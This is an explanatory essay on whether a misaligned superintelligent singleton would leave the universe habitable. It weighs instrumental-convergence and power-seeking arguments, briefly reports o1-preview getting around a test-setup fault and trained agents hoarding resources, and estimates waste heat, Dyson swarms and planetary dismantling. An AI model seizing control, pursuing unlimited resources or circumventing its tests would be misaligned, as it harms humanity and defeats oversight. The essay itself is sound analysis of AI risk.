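# Would a single dominant superintelligence leave the universe habitable for biological life?

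## What a singleton is and what the claim says

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term to discuss humanity's long-run future. Writers on AI safety have since argued that if this agency were a machine far more capable than people and indifferent to living things, its use of energy and matter would end life on Earth and might stop life from beginning anywhere else within its reach. This prediction rests on several separate claims, some about physics and some about what such a machine would want, and a person can accept some of them without the rest.

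### Bostrom's definition

According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Nobody can overrule a singleton, but these powers don't determine its purpose, so we can't infer from its existence alone what it will do with forests, for example.

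Bostrom's examples of what could be a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. A singleton could also have no central body. One example is a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people keep the code and can check on one another, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join, and the code could become universal. If it also coordinates people's actions globally, Bostrom counts the code and its adherents together as an "agency".

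A singleton could contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background rules that its inhabitants hardly noticed. In Bostrom's view, singletons can be good, bad or neutral, but all can solve global coordination problems. The word therefore doesn't imply that a singleton is hostile or artificial. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes the case that worries people. According to the entry, a singleton need not support a civilisation, and may destroy the existing one when it comes to power.

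A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach, because it would then have rivals. Many singletons could exist at once, however, if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that surveillance and other security technologies might then make it permanent. A singleton with bad goals could therefore last indefinitely.

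### Other terms in the argument

A superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* defines misalignment in much the same way, as a divergence between a system's goals and those of the people who build it. Misalignment does not require malice. A machine built to prove theorems could be a disaster for frogs simply because its goals do not involve them.

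Habitability means the physical conditions that let biological life persist or arise: a tolerable temperature, liquid water, usable light and the right materials. A catastrophe can kill many organisms without ending habitability. The asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs left air, oceans and sunlight, and the survivors' descendants spread into the habitats left empty. If the sunlight or the oceans had gone too, life would not have recovered.

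"Universe" here should also mean only the reachable universe, the region that probes leaving now could still get to. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving here today to ever catch up with them. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), puts the radius of the reachable universe at 16.5 billion light years for anything travelling at the speed of light. That region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable, and about three galaxies become unreachable each year. Slower craft would get less far. The chapter on the expanding universe in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) describes the same boundary, which most of the galaxies in a picture like the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed.

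So the question of whether a singleton would leave the universe habitable can sensibly be about, at most, the part reachable from Earth. Life beyond that is safe from anything that starts here. Bostrom's remark about distant singletons can be quantified in the same way. On Ord's figures, two singletons that began expanding today from points more than 33 billion light years apart could never reach the same galaxy.

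These distances assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes a survey of millions of galaxies whose early results suggest that the acceleration is weakening, though cosmologists sharply disagree about whether to believe this. A modest weakening would leave the distances roughly the same. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might no longer be a fixed limit on how many galaxies anyone could reach.

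The Fermi question is why nobody has observed another civilisation, given how many stars there are and how much time has passed. It matters here because Earth is presumably not the only place where somebody could build a dominant machine. If such machines tend to arise and spread, some may have had a head start of a billion years or more, so it is puzzling that nobody has seen signs of them. One family of answers is that there is a great filter, a step that almost no world gets past.

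### Three outcomes that people run together

"The end of life" can mean that life on Earth ends, that new life can no longer arise elsewhere, or that no minds of any kind remain. Discussions of AI catastrophe switch freely between these meanings, even though each outcome could happen without the other two.

Suppose a machine takes apart the Earth, including its biosphere, and uses the materials to build computers that run billions of digital minds, some of them emulations of scanned human brains. The machine never sends anything beyond the solar system. This ends life on Earth, but planets around other stars are as likely to produce life as they were before, and more minds exist than ever.

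Or suppose a singleton leaves the Earth and the Sun unchanged but sends out probes to enclose or dismantle every other star they can reach, across billions of galaxies. People and whales would survive, but the wet, rocky planets around those stars would lose the long, steady supply of light that might have allowed life to begin. This could happen without a misaligned machine. A human government that regarded starlight falling on bare rock as waste might choose it, and doing so would kill nothing if the planets were lifeless.

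The remaining case is a machine with no inner experience that kills every creature with a brain, leaves the plants, fungi and bacteria alone, and never leaves Earth. Other planets can still produce life, and animals might evolve again on this one in a few hundred million years. For the time being, though, there is no conscious being anywhere, assuming that plants, fungi and bacteria have no minds and that nobody lived elsewhere to begin with. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar scenario with advanced technology, an "uninhabited society" that builds complicated structures but in which no being is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay that discusses the passage, objects that Bostrom never spells out what would be bad about such a society, or for whom.

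The verdict depends on which outcome someone has in mind. A person who cares only about minds might be content with the solar system full of emulations, but a conservationist would probably call it the worst outcome.

### The argument as a chain

Laid out in order, the case that a dominant superintelligence would end life has five links.

1. One agent gains control. A misaligned superintelligence becomes a singleton, and nobody is left who could stop it.
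2. It wants more resources. Whatever its final goal is, more energy and more matter help it get there.
3. Its use of them ends habitability. It takes the sunlight, heats the surroundings or digs up the ground, and living things lose the conditions they need.
4. It does not pay to spare life. Keeping a biosphere going would cost it some share of what it could otherwise have, and it declines.
5. It spreads. Its probes do the same around other stars and in other galaxies.

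These claims need different kinds of evidence. The claim that one agent gains control is a forecast about technology and politics. The claim about habitability is a matter of physics. Given a rate of energy use, one can calculate the effect on a planet's temperature without a theory of machine psychology. We can also use physics to work out how fast and how far probes could travel, but not whether the machine would choose to send them.

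Most of the disagreement is about whether a singleton would want more resources and decline to spare life. These are claims about motives, which calculations about waste heat can't settle. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* observes that experts who give very different odds of catastrophe mostly share the premise that a general AI would probably use its power in ways that harm people. The essay sets out to test that premise with ideas from evolutionary biology and game theory.

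Spreading is the step that astronomers can partly check. Ord points out that if the civilisations that spread through space are also fairly likely to re-engineer stars or galaxies, then we can look for traces in every galaxy we can see. Even if only a small fraction of civilisations ever got that far, a search could cover billions of galaxies at once. But a machine that sterilised its own planet and then stopped would leave nothing for a distant telescope to find. One that did spread could also, as Ord notes, delay any conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer warn anyone in its path. An empty sky is therefore evidence that conspicuous, expanding machines are not common, but it is much weaker evidence about what a machine built here would do to the Earth.

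The outcomes also depend on different links. To end life on Earth, the machine needs control, a use for local resources that ruins the planet, and no inclination to hold back, but it doesn't need to leave the solar system. To make new life impossible elsewhere, it has to spread, whether or not it spares the Earth. The disappearance of all minds requires two further claims that the five links don't include: that the machine is not itself conscious, and that it keeps no conscious beings of any sort. It is also unclear how much these outcomes depend on there being a single controller, since a crowd of competing machines could use up the same sunlight.

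### The strong claim, and its "if"

*If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* (plex, 2024), a short text on the AI risk Q&A site aisafety.info, states the strong claim plainly. plex argues that if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, nature would not recover the way many people take comfort in thinking it would after a nuclear war or a runaway greenhouse effect. The superintelligence would still be there, competing with plants and animals for the same sunlight and atoms, and it would be far better at getting them. plex compares this to how humans have hunted and outcompeted other species, except that this time humans would be among the slower competitors.

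The text then argues that a planet is a poor way to use atoms, because each square metre of usable surface sits on top of millions of tonnes of rock and magma. (This figure is right, since the Earth's mass divided by its surface area is nearly twelve million tonnes per square metre.) Self-replicating factories could strip-mine the planet, launch the material into space and use it to build structures that catch a large part of the Sun's output. Other stars would follow. The likely end state, plex thinks, is no Earth, no biological life, and a growing sphere of darkness in the Milky Way. The text therefore covers the end of life on Earth and the loss of much of life's prospects elsewhere, but does not claim that all minds would vanish.

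The claim is conditional on humans already being extinct, which readers tend to overlook. Several critics objected that a misaligned AI might well leave some people alive. plex answered that this was a different question, since the text is about whether nature would survive an AI that had wiped out humanity. plex put the chance of that below 0.1%. One critic put it at about 1%, partly out of doubt about the whole line of reasoning, but put the chance of nature surviving in the tens of percent if most people died and a few were kept.

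A small change of wording makes that big a jump because an AI that has killed every human was unwilling to give up even a little to keep people alive. Assuming extinction therefore rules out most of the scenarios in which the AI would spare something, so the fourth link in the chain needs little further support. Allowing for a handful of survivors brings those scenarios back.

There are still a few ways people could die and nature survive. plex allows for extreme human misuse, and for a system that is misaligned with people but happens to value nature for its own sake. Readers of the text also suggested that the machine might kill people because they could switch it off, but spare a forest because it poses no such danger. That wouldn't give the machine a lasting reason to leave the forest alone. If it still wanted more energy once the people were gone, it would have a reason to clear the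 trees and use the sunlight that falls on them.

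## Why an agent with almost any goal might want all available resources

People who expect a machine to keep seeking more energy, whatever its goal, usually argue that energy and matter help with nearly everything.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that a system will have them unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) found the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. We wouldn't say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though most have a good reason to. Bostrom called the idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) would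 share some intermediate goals.

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence could care only about calculating digits of pi.
2. A few things, including survival, better technology and more resources, raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this and act on it.
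4. So many intelligent agents will probably pursue these things, and we can predict this without knowing their final goals.

People stop accumulating resources at some point, and much of what they accumulate is for status. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no neighbours to compete with for status might still want more than enough computing power to run its own mind, because the value of resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. A person would have little use for a thousand tonnes of iron ore, but a machine with mature manufacturing technology could turn it into something that serves its goal.

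### One vase, kept safe

Suppose a singleton's only goal is to keep a porcelain vase in a Lisbon museum from breaking. It would still benefit from more computing power to forecast earthquakes, spare parts for the display case and for itself, and defences against thieves, asteroids and careless visitors. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that cares only about its home planet. Such an agent could use resources from elsewhere to find better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it.

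Each extra safeguard helps less than the one before. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gives the chance that at least one of n independent safeguards works as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that each one works. If p is 0.9, one safeguard gives a 90% chance, two give 99%, and the tenth adds less than one in a billion. The gain never reaches zero, so whether the machine keeps adding safeguards depends on how many resources the next one would take.

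Bostrom thinks an agent could colonise a large part of the universe with very little effort. Once it can build a spacecraft that copies itself, it only has to build and launch one that works, so even a tiny gain could make colonisation worthwhile. This applies even to a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. If it had no better use for the extra resources, it could use them to keep checking that there really were 32.

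Bostrom notes some exceptions. A singleton might have a very high discount rate, a final value that forbids some technology, or a binding commitment not to develop it. It might also avoid technologies that could threaten its own stability. This last exception is a problem for the vase example, because a probe that copies itself for millions of years might eventually produce a faulty copy that comes back and threatens the vase. When the benefit of another star is less than one chance in a billion, even a very small risk of this outweighs it. The machine would then have a reason to leave distant stars alone and take only what it could supervise closely, including the Earth.

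### What the theorems prove

The vase is one goal, and an example can't show that most goals work this way. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a general result. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step between states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing moves. An optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power that an agent has in state s as:

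Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V*(s) is the total reward an optimal policy would collect from s onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state gives an agent a lot of power if it's a good place to start from, on average across the goals the agent might have.

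*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a toy example in which an agent must irreversibly choose to shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. The left room contains one state where the agent can stay for good and the right room contains two, so with shutdown there are four places to settle. The agent is assumed to be so patient that only the long run matters. Across all the ways to assign a given list of rewards to the states, each of the four places has the highest reward equally often, so shutdown is the best choice in at most a quarter of the assignments.

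Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least half of the shuffles. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three-quarters. Their general theorem covers any two moves that lead to separate regions. If one region contains a copy of everything the other offers, moving there is optimal at least as often as moving to the other.

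This toy world contains no energy, raw materials or other agents. To get from keeping options open to taking resources, Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorem also describes perfect optimisers. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and turns to learned policies in a later chapter.

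Thorstad objects mainly to the shuffling. An agent acts on the values it has, so it's unclear why we should care what it would do if someone rearranged them. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal at least as often as entering either room. Either most agents really would enter, which would give engineers an easy way to neutralise them, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat Dreamland as it treats shutdown. In the second case, we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

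This is a good objection to counting states, since their number depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It is much weaker against the vase argument, which doesn't count anything. Thorstad has a separate objection to both arguments. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, which is a much stronger claim than that they find power useful.

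### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that resources could be useful to an agent without it being rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow would rather have the time it would take to become one. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

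To test the general claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. We don't expect Sia to like any possible world more than any other, and we can't infer from how much it likes one world how much it likes the rest. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. When there are more than two actions, or further decisions to come, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. For example, if ten prizes come up one at a time and taking one ends the game, Sia will usually pass on the first, because there is only a one-in-ten chance that it is Sia's favourite.

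Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or even survival in Sia, a hypothetical superintelligent agent. Sia might play Russian roulette, for example, if surviving each round offered another choice and the safe option ended the game.

Sia, Gallow's hypothetical superintelligence, has desires about everything that happens, including its own actions, so it's as likely to hate mining iron ore for its own sake as to enjoy it. In a one-off choice, the ore also has no later use, so we should expect an even split between mining and not mining. We can learn little from that about instrumental reasons, which concern being better placed for later decisions. In sequences of decisions, Gallow does find a bias towards having more options, which resources often provide.

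In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. Tarsney treats each position an agent could reach as a set of gambles over final outcomes, and counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers all the same gambles and some extra ones. Under this definition, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

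If the extra gambles extend the set in every direction, the agent chooses the stronger position with probability 1. This is because the stronger position offers every gamble close to the agent's favourite in the weaker position, including one that shifts a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. The agent prefers that gamble unless it values all outcomes equally. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

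Tarsney admits that real options rarely compare so neatly, because most choices involve giving something up. If one position offers a relabelled version of the other's options plus some extras, the proof shows only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose it. Tarsney also shows that no notion of power that works for all goals can rank every pair of options. But Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

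A singleton deciding whether to expand is close to that case. With the resources of other stars, it could still do almost everything it could have done at home, and a great deal more. The main thing it would give up is an untouched universe. If its goal concerns only end results, such as digits of pi, it loses nothing it values. If it cares how it gets those results, or what it leaves alone, Tarsney's theorem no longer applies and Gallow's even split becomes more plausible. The answer therefore depends on which sort of goal training tends to produce, which neither set of proofs establishes.

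### Where an appetite might stop

Some goals might be limited enough that an agent would stop before using all available resources. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that we shouldn't rely on this. The essay mainly asks whether a superintelligence would leave Earth the small share of sunlight that reaches it, which is in doubt only if the superintelligence has a use for all the rest. Yudkowsky thinks it would, because capable systems "go hard", meaning that they look for errors, back up and try other routes. The chess program Stockfish contests every pawn without any passion for chess, and a version that gave up a pawn or two would be no simpler to build.

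**Satisficing.** A satisficer accepts any plan that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky replies that building a maximiser, a machine that always seeks more, would also meet the standard. This might even be the easiest plan for a lazy agent. A satisficer could therefore build one, but it would also have many other acceptable plans, and if it picked the one with the fewest side effects, it would have no reason to build a maximiser. The reply is stronger over long periods. If a satisficer had a one in a thousand chance of building a maximiser each year, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years.

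**Goals limited in space or time.** The vase example shows that limiting a goal in space may achieve little, but limiting it in time does more. The nearest star beyond the Sun is over four light years away, so a machine that cares about nothing after next Tuesday can't benefit from any other star. It could still do a lot of damage on Earth before then. Yudkowsky argues that training is more likely to produce a goal covering everything the system can represent, because such a goal is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit its reach. His essay gives no measurements to support this claim about which goals are simpler for training to produce. The training he describes rewards a model for answering a question, which is a task with an end.

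**Steep discounting.** An agent might value later benefits so much less than immediate ones that investment isn't worthwhile. Bostrom points out that exponential discounting wouldn't make an expansion gradually stop, because it reduces the present value of the resources a future launch would use and of those it would bring by the same factor. But this assumes that the wait between launch and return stays the same. For the machine guarding the vase, the wait grows with distance, since whatever it gains from a star has to come back to Lisbon. If it valued benefits 5% less for each year of delay, a return trip of a thousand years would have to bring back about 2 × 10²² times the resources it used. Such a machine would leave most of the galaxy alone. Discounting wouldn't protect the Earth, though, because its materials are available immediately.

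**Diminishing returns.** Vallstrom suggests that there may be no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, because the benefits of extra resources eventually become insignificant. In Vallstrom's definition, returns diminish if they grow more slowly than every root (square, cube and so on) of the amount used. Logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds the same benefit, meet this definition. The evidence comes from people, whose life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Rich countries also gain very little well-being from using more resources.

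Diminishing returns probably wouldn't restrain a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, since the billionth is worth exactly as much to it as the first. They may also do little to restrain an agent with logarithmic returns, which values each doubling of its resources equally. Expanding from one star to a galaxy of 100 billion stars takes about 37 doublings, and expanding from there to all of the roughly 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe takes about 34 more. If each doubling took the same effort, the agent would find the second expansion nearly as worthwhile as the first. Diminishing returns would stop an agent from expanding only when the effort, the risks or its other goals outweighed the small gains that remained.

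**Mixed goals.** Training might give a machine many goals, most of them easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky thinks that one unbounded goal among a hundred would be enough to make it want all available resources, because it could always do a bit better on that goal by using more energy. This argument works if the machine adds up how well it meets each goal and expansion doesn't affect the other ninety-nine. Once it has satisfied those, only the unbounded goal still affects what it does. But some of the others might count against expansion, as Thorstad's concern for other people counts against robbing banks. Having many goals prevents unlimited expansion only if some of them count against it strongly enough to outweigh the unbounded goal.

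Yudkowsky's remaining answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and an easygoing machine probably won't manage this. That's a fair reason to expect persistent machines, but developers select for persistence at the tasks they set, and they also have to pay for computing time. A system that worked hard until it had a cure and then stopped would suit them well. The pressure from developers would also end once a singleton was in control and could prevent anyone from building a replacement. The outcome would then depend on how many resources that singleton wanted.

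### What existing models can tell us

Some simple trained agents have kept gathering a resource after it stopped being useful. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then deforested new environments. Thorstad doubts that this behavior would carry over to language models, which have learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

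Thorstad also tried a small test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was far from the best available. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. This suggests that a badly worded instruction needn't produce a monstrous plan. But this was only one conversation, the model only had to describe a choice, and a machine seeking power would have good reason to give the same answer.

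Yudkowsky cites as evidence a security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model got around a fault in the test setup and completed its task by a route the testers hadn't planned. The model was persistent, but it was still doing the task they had given it. The incident doesn't show that it wanted computing power for anything else, or that it would have continued once it had finished.

This is only weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would take the resources of other stars. None of these systems could have gained lasting control of an energy supply, and Yudkowsky notes that we can't infer that someone lacks ambition if they have never had the chance to act on it. A more direct test would offer a model resources that it didn't need for its task, and see whether it took them even though doing so would leave other people worse off. But a laboratory could safely offer only some extra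 money or computing time, and a model that turned those down might still accept something much larger, such as the resources of a galaxy.

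## How energy and material use would end life on a planet

A machine that kept increasing its energy use could make a planet uninhabitable without attacking its living things. Any energy it used on the ground would end up as heat. Collectors in space could block the sunlight, and the machine would have to mine the material for them somewhere. We can use physics to estimate roughly how much heating, shading and mining the Earth could take, and how soon the damage would come.

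### Waste heat on the surface

Nearly all the energy people use turns into heat. A car engine heats the air, and friction in the brakes and tyres soon turns the car's motion into heat as well. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until the Earth loses energy as fast as it gains it.

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance as:

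S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

The left side is the energy coming in. S is the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Dividing by four averages the sunlight over the whole globe, including the night side. Q is the heat from technology. The right side is the radiation going out, where T is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), σ is a physical constant and τ decreases as the greenhouse effect strengthens.

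On these figures the Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. All of humanity's energy use adds about 0.04, while the greenhouse gases that people have released add 2.7. So waste heat hardly matters to the global climate today, but it would if energy use kept growing. The warming it causes is:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]

T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin or 15 °C. For a rise of 30 degrees, T has to reach 318 kelvin. Since (318/288)⁴ is about 1.486, Q has to be 0.486 × 238, or about 116 watts per square metre, which is about 2,900 times today's value. At 1% growth a year, this takes ln(2,900)/ln(1.01), or about 800 years. If Q doubles every year, it takes eleven and a half years, because 2¹¹·⁵ is about 2,900.

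| Warming | Heat needed (watts per square metre) | Years from now at 1% growth | Years from now at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 20 | 630 | 9 |
| 30 °C | 116 | 800 | 11.5 |
| 42 °C | 172 | 840 | 12 |

Balbi and Lingam chose two warming thresholds. Ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of about 6 degrees could cause biodiversity to collapse around the world. A rise of 42 degrees could start a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet loses much of its water. They conclude that a planet would stop being habitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by about 1% a year. They count from when growth began, which for humans was around 1800, so their figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since then, and that rate would halve the times in the third column.

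If energy use doubled every year, there would be little warning. After five years the Earth would be less than half a degree warmer, and seven years later the oceans would be at risk.

The model uses one temperature for the whole planet and leaves out changes in cloud and ice. Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions in 2100. Their formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming from waste heat, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54, so the formula may slightly underestimate the warming. Errors of this size barely change when the damage would occur. Even a machine that produced a tenth as much heat would delay it by little more than three doublings of energy use.

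The source of the energy matters more. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels all add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Sunlight that lands on a solar panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only from the light that the ground would have reflected. The model gives a rise of about 27 degrees if perfectly black panels covered the whole planet. To heat the Earth further, a machine running on sunlight would have to bring in more of it with mirrors or collectors in space.

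Plants would be no better off, because the panels above them would block their light. If the panels turned a quarter of the light into electricity, they would cover all the land and sea by the time the machine used about 2,100 times as much energy as people do now. That takes eleven doublings of energy use, so the plants would die at about the same time as the heat would have killed them.

A machine would have little reason of its own to keep the planet cool. Warming of 30°C would be catastrophic for mammals but would only slightly increase the energy the machine needs for computing. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, uses the Landauer limit, which is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of memory. This minimum is proportional to temperature, so that much warming would raise it by about 10%.

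The heating would be reversible until the Earth lost its water. If the machine moved its industry into space before then, the planet would cool, and whatever had survived could spread. The machine would probably have to move at some point, because even at 116 watts per square metre, its total power would be less than one six-billionth of the Sun's output.

### Collectors around the Sun

To use much more of the Sun's output, the machine could build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of orbiting collectors that capture much of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson, for whom the swarm is named, suggested in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) that any intelligent species might surround its star with an artificial biosphere within a few thousand years of becoming industrial.

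Wright (2020) explains in *Dyson Spheres* that the solid shell around a star often shown in films and novels would not stay in place. The star's gravity pulls equally on all sides of the shell, so no net force keeps it centred, and a small push could send it drifting into the star. Separate collectors, each in its own orbit, don't have this problem.

The effect on the Earth depends partly on whether the collectors are outside or inside its orbit. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) considers a sphere made of solar cells. If the sphere were outside the Earth's orbit, sunlight would still reach us, but the Earth would get hotter. The cells would warm up and send infrared radiation back towards us from every direction where there is now cold, dark space.

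According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters found that a complete sphere of this kind would warm the Earth by 140 degrees. Nothing on the surface could survive that much warming, which in Balbi and Lingam's model would require more than 900 extra watts per square metre, nearly four times what the surface now absorbs from the Sun.

A partial sphere could be much less harmful. Peters found that one 2.13 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is could turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity while warming the Earth by less than 3 degrees. It would cover 22% of the sky as seen from the Sun and need silicon weighing nearly twice as much as the Moon. Peters says a complete sphere would require some way of cooling the planet. pv magazine's report that Peters concluded a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would not endanger life is therefore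 true of the partial sphere, but not of a complete one without cooling.

The partial sphere would supply about 760 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. A machine could have that much power without making the Earth uninhabitable, as long as it stopped there and put the collectors in the right place.

A superintelligence might prefer to put its solar collectors closer to the Sun. Peters needed the solar cells to stay cool because they work badly when hot, but Wright, who considers the limits for any kind of technology, finds that the best use of a given mass is generally a small, hot sphere near the star. By Wright's formula for computing, moving a complete sphere from Mercury's distance to the Earth's would allow about 70% more computation but require nearly seven times the area. A machine short of material would therefore get more computation by building near the Sun, where the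 structure would block sunlight from reaching the Earth.

### Dark before cold

If the swarm blocked the Sun and used the energy where it collected it, the Earth would go dark but stay fairly warm, rather than freeze as people often say it would.

A Dyson swarm can't keep the energy it collects. Wright points out that a star's output is so large that any structure storing it would soon hold enough energy to break itself apart. A swarm that ran computers or factories would therefore have to radiate energy as fast as it took it in. Dyson had already noted that the surroundings of a hidden star would shine as strongly as the star itself, but in the infrared.

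A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would radiate at about 360 °C, which is too cool to glow visibly. From Earth it would be a dark disc covering about 45 degrees of the sky, and the energy reaching us would be the same as before. Plants and algae couldn't use it, because infrared of this kind can't drive photosynthesis. Animals would soon starve, though some microbes deep in the rock live on chemical energy and might not be affected.

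The average temperature is harder to predict. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of this infrared, which could make the surface up to 27 °C warmer. But water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of it high in the atmosphere. If none reached the ground directly, a rough energy balance gives a surface temperature of about 5 °C. This suggests an average between 5 and 42 °C, so most of the sea would stay liquid.

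All this assumes that the swarm radiates equally in every direction. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that the surfaces that collect energy and those that get rid of it needn't be in the same place. If the swarm pointed its radiators away from the plane in which the planets orbit, very little heat would reach the Earth, and it would freeze after all.

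The Earth would also get colder if the energy left the swarm in some other form, such as a laser beam or the motion of probes launched towards other galaxies, or if it were stored for a long time. An ordinary battery couldn't hold enough, but Wright mentions antimatter as a possibility. Energy used in these ways doesn't warm the radiators, so less infrared reaches the Earth.

If a third of the energy left in this way, the Earth's temperature would fall by about 10% on the kelvin scale, or nearly 28 degrees. By Wright's formula, a swarm at Mercury's distance could send away at most about 95% of the energy it collects. The remaining 5% would keep the Earth at only about −140 °C. The oceans would eventually freeze right through, although this would take a long time because they hold a lot of heat.

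### Taking planets apart

The most detailed plan for getting the large amount of material a swarm needs starts with Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. That is more than mirrors would need, so a superintelligence could enclose the Sun without taking any material from the Earth.

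They estimate that taking Mercury apart would take 31 years and 85 days, on these assumptions:

- The machine starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A third of the solar energy that the collectors catch arrives back at Mercury in a usable form.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material into space, and the rest goes on processing it or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in the right orbit.
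- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

The process is fast because the energy collected powers more mining. The first square kilometre of collectors would catch about 9 billion watts, of which about 300 million would go into lifting material. At 9 million joules per kilogram, that power would lift enough material in five years for several hundred more square kilometres of collectors. Each of those would supply the energy to lift material for several hundred more, and after about six rounds the collectors would surround the Sun.

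Most of the mining happens in the last four years. If the collectors blocked light in proportion to their area, sunlight on Earth would dim very little for 25 years and then disappear within a few years.

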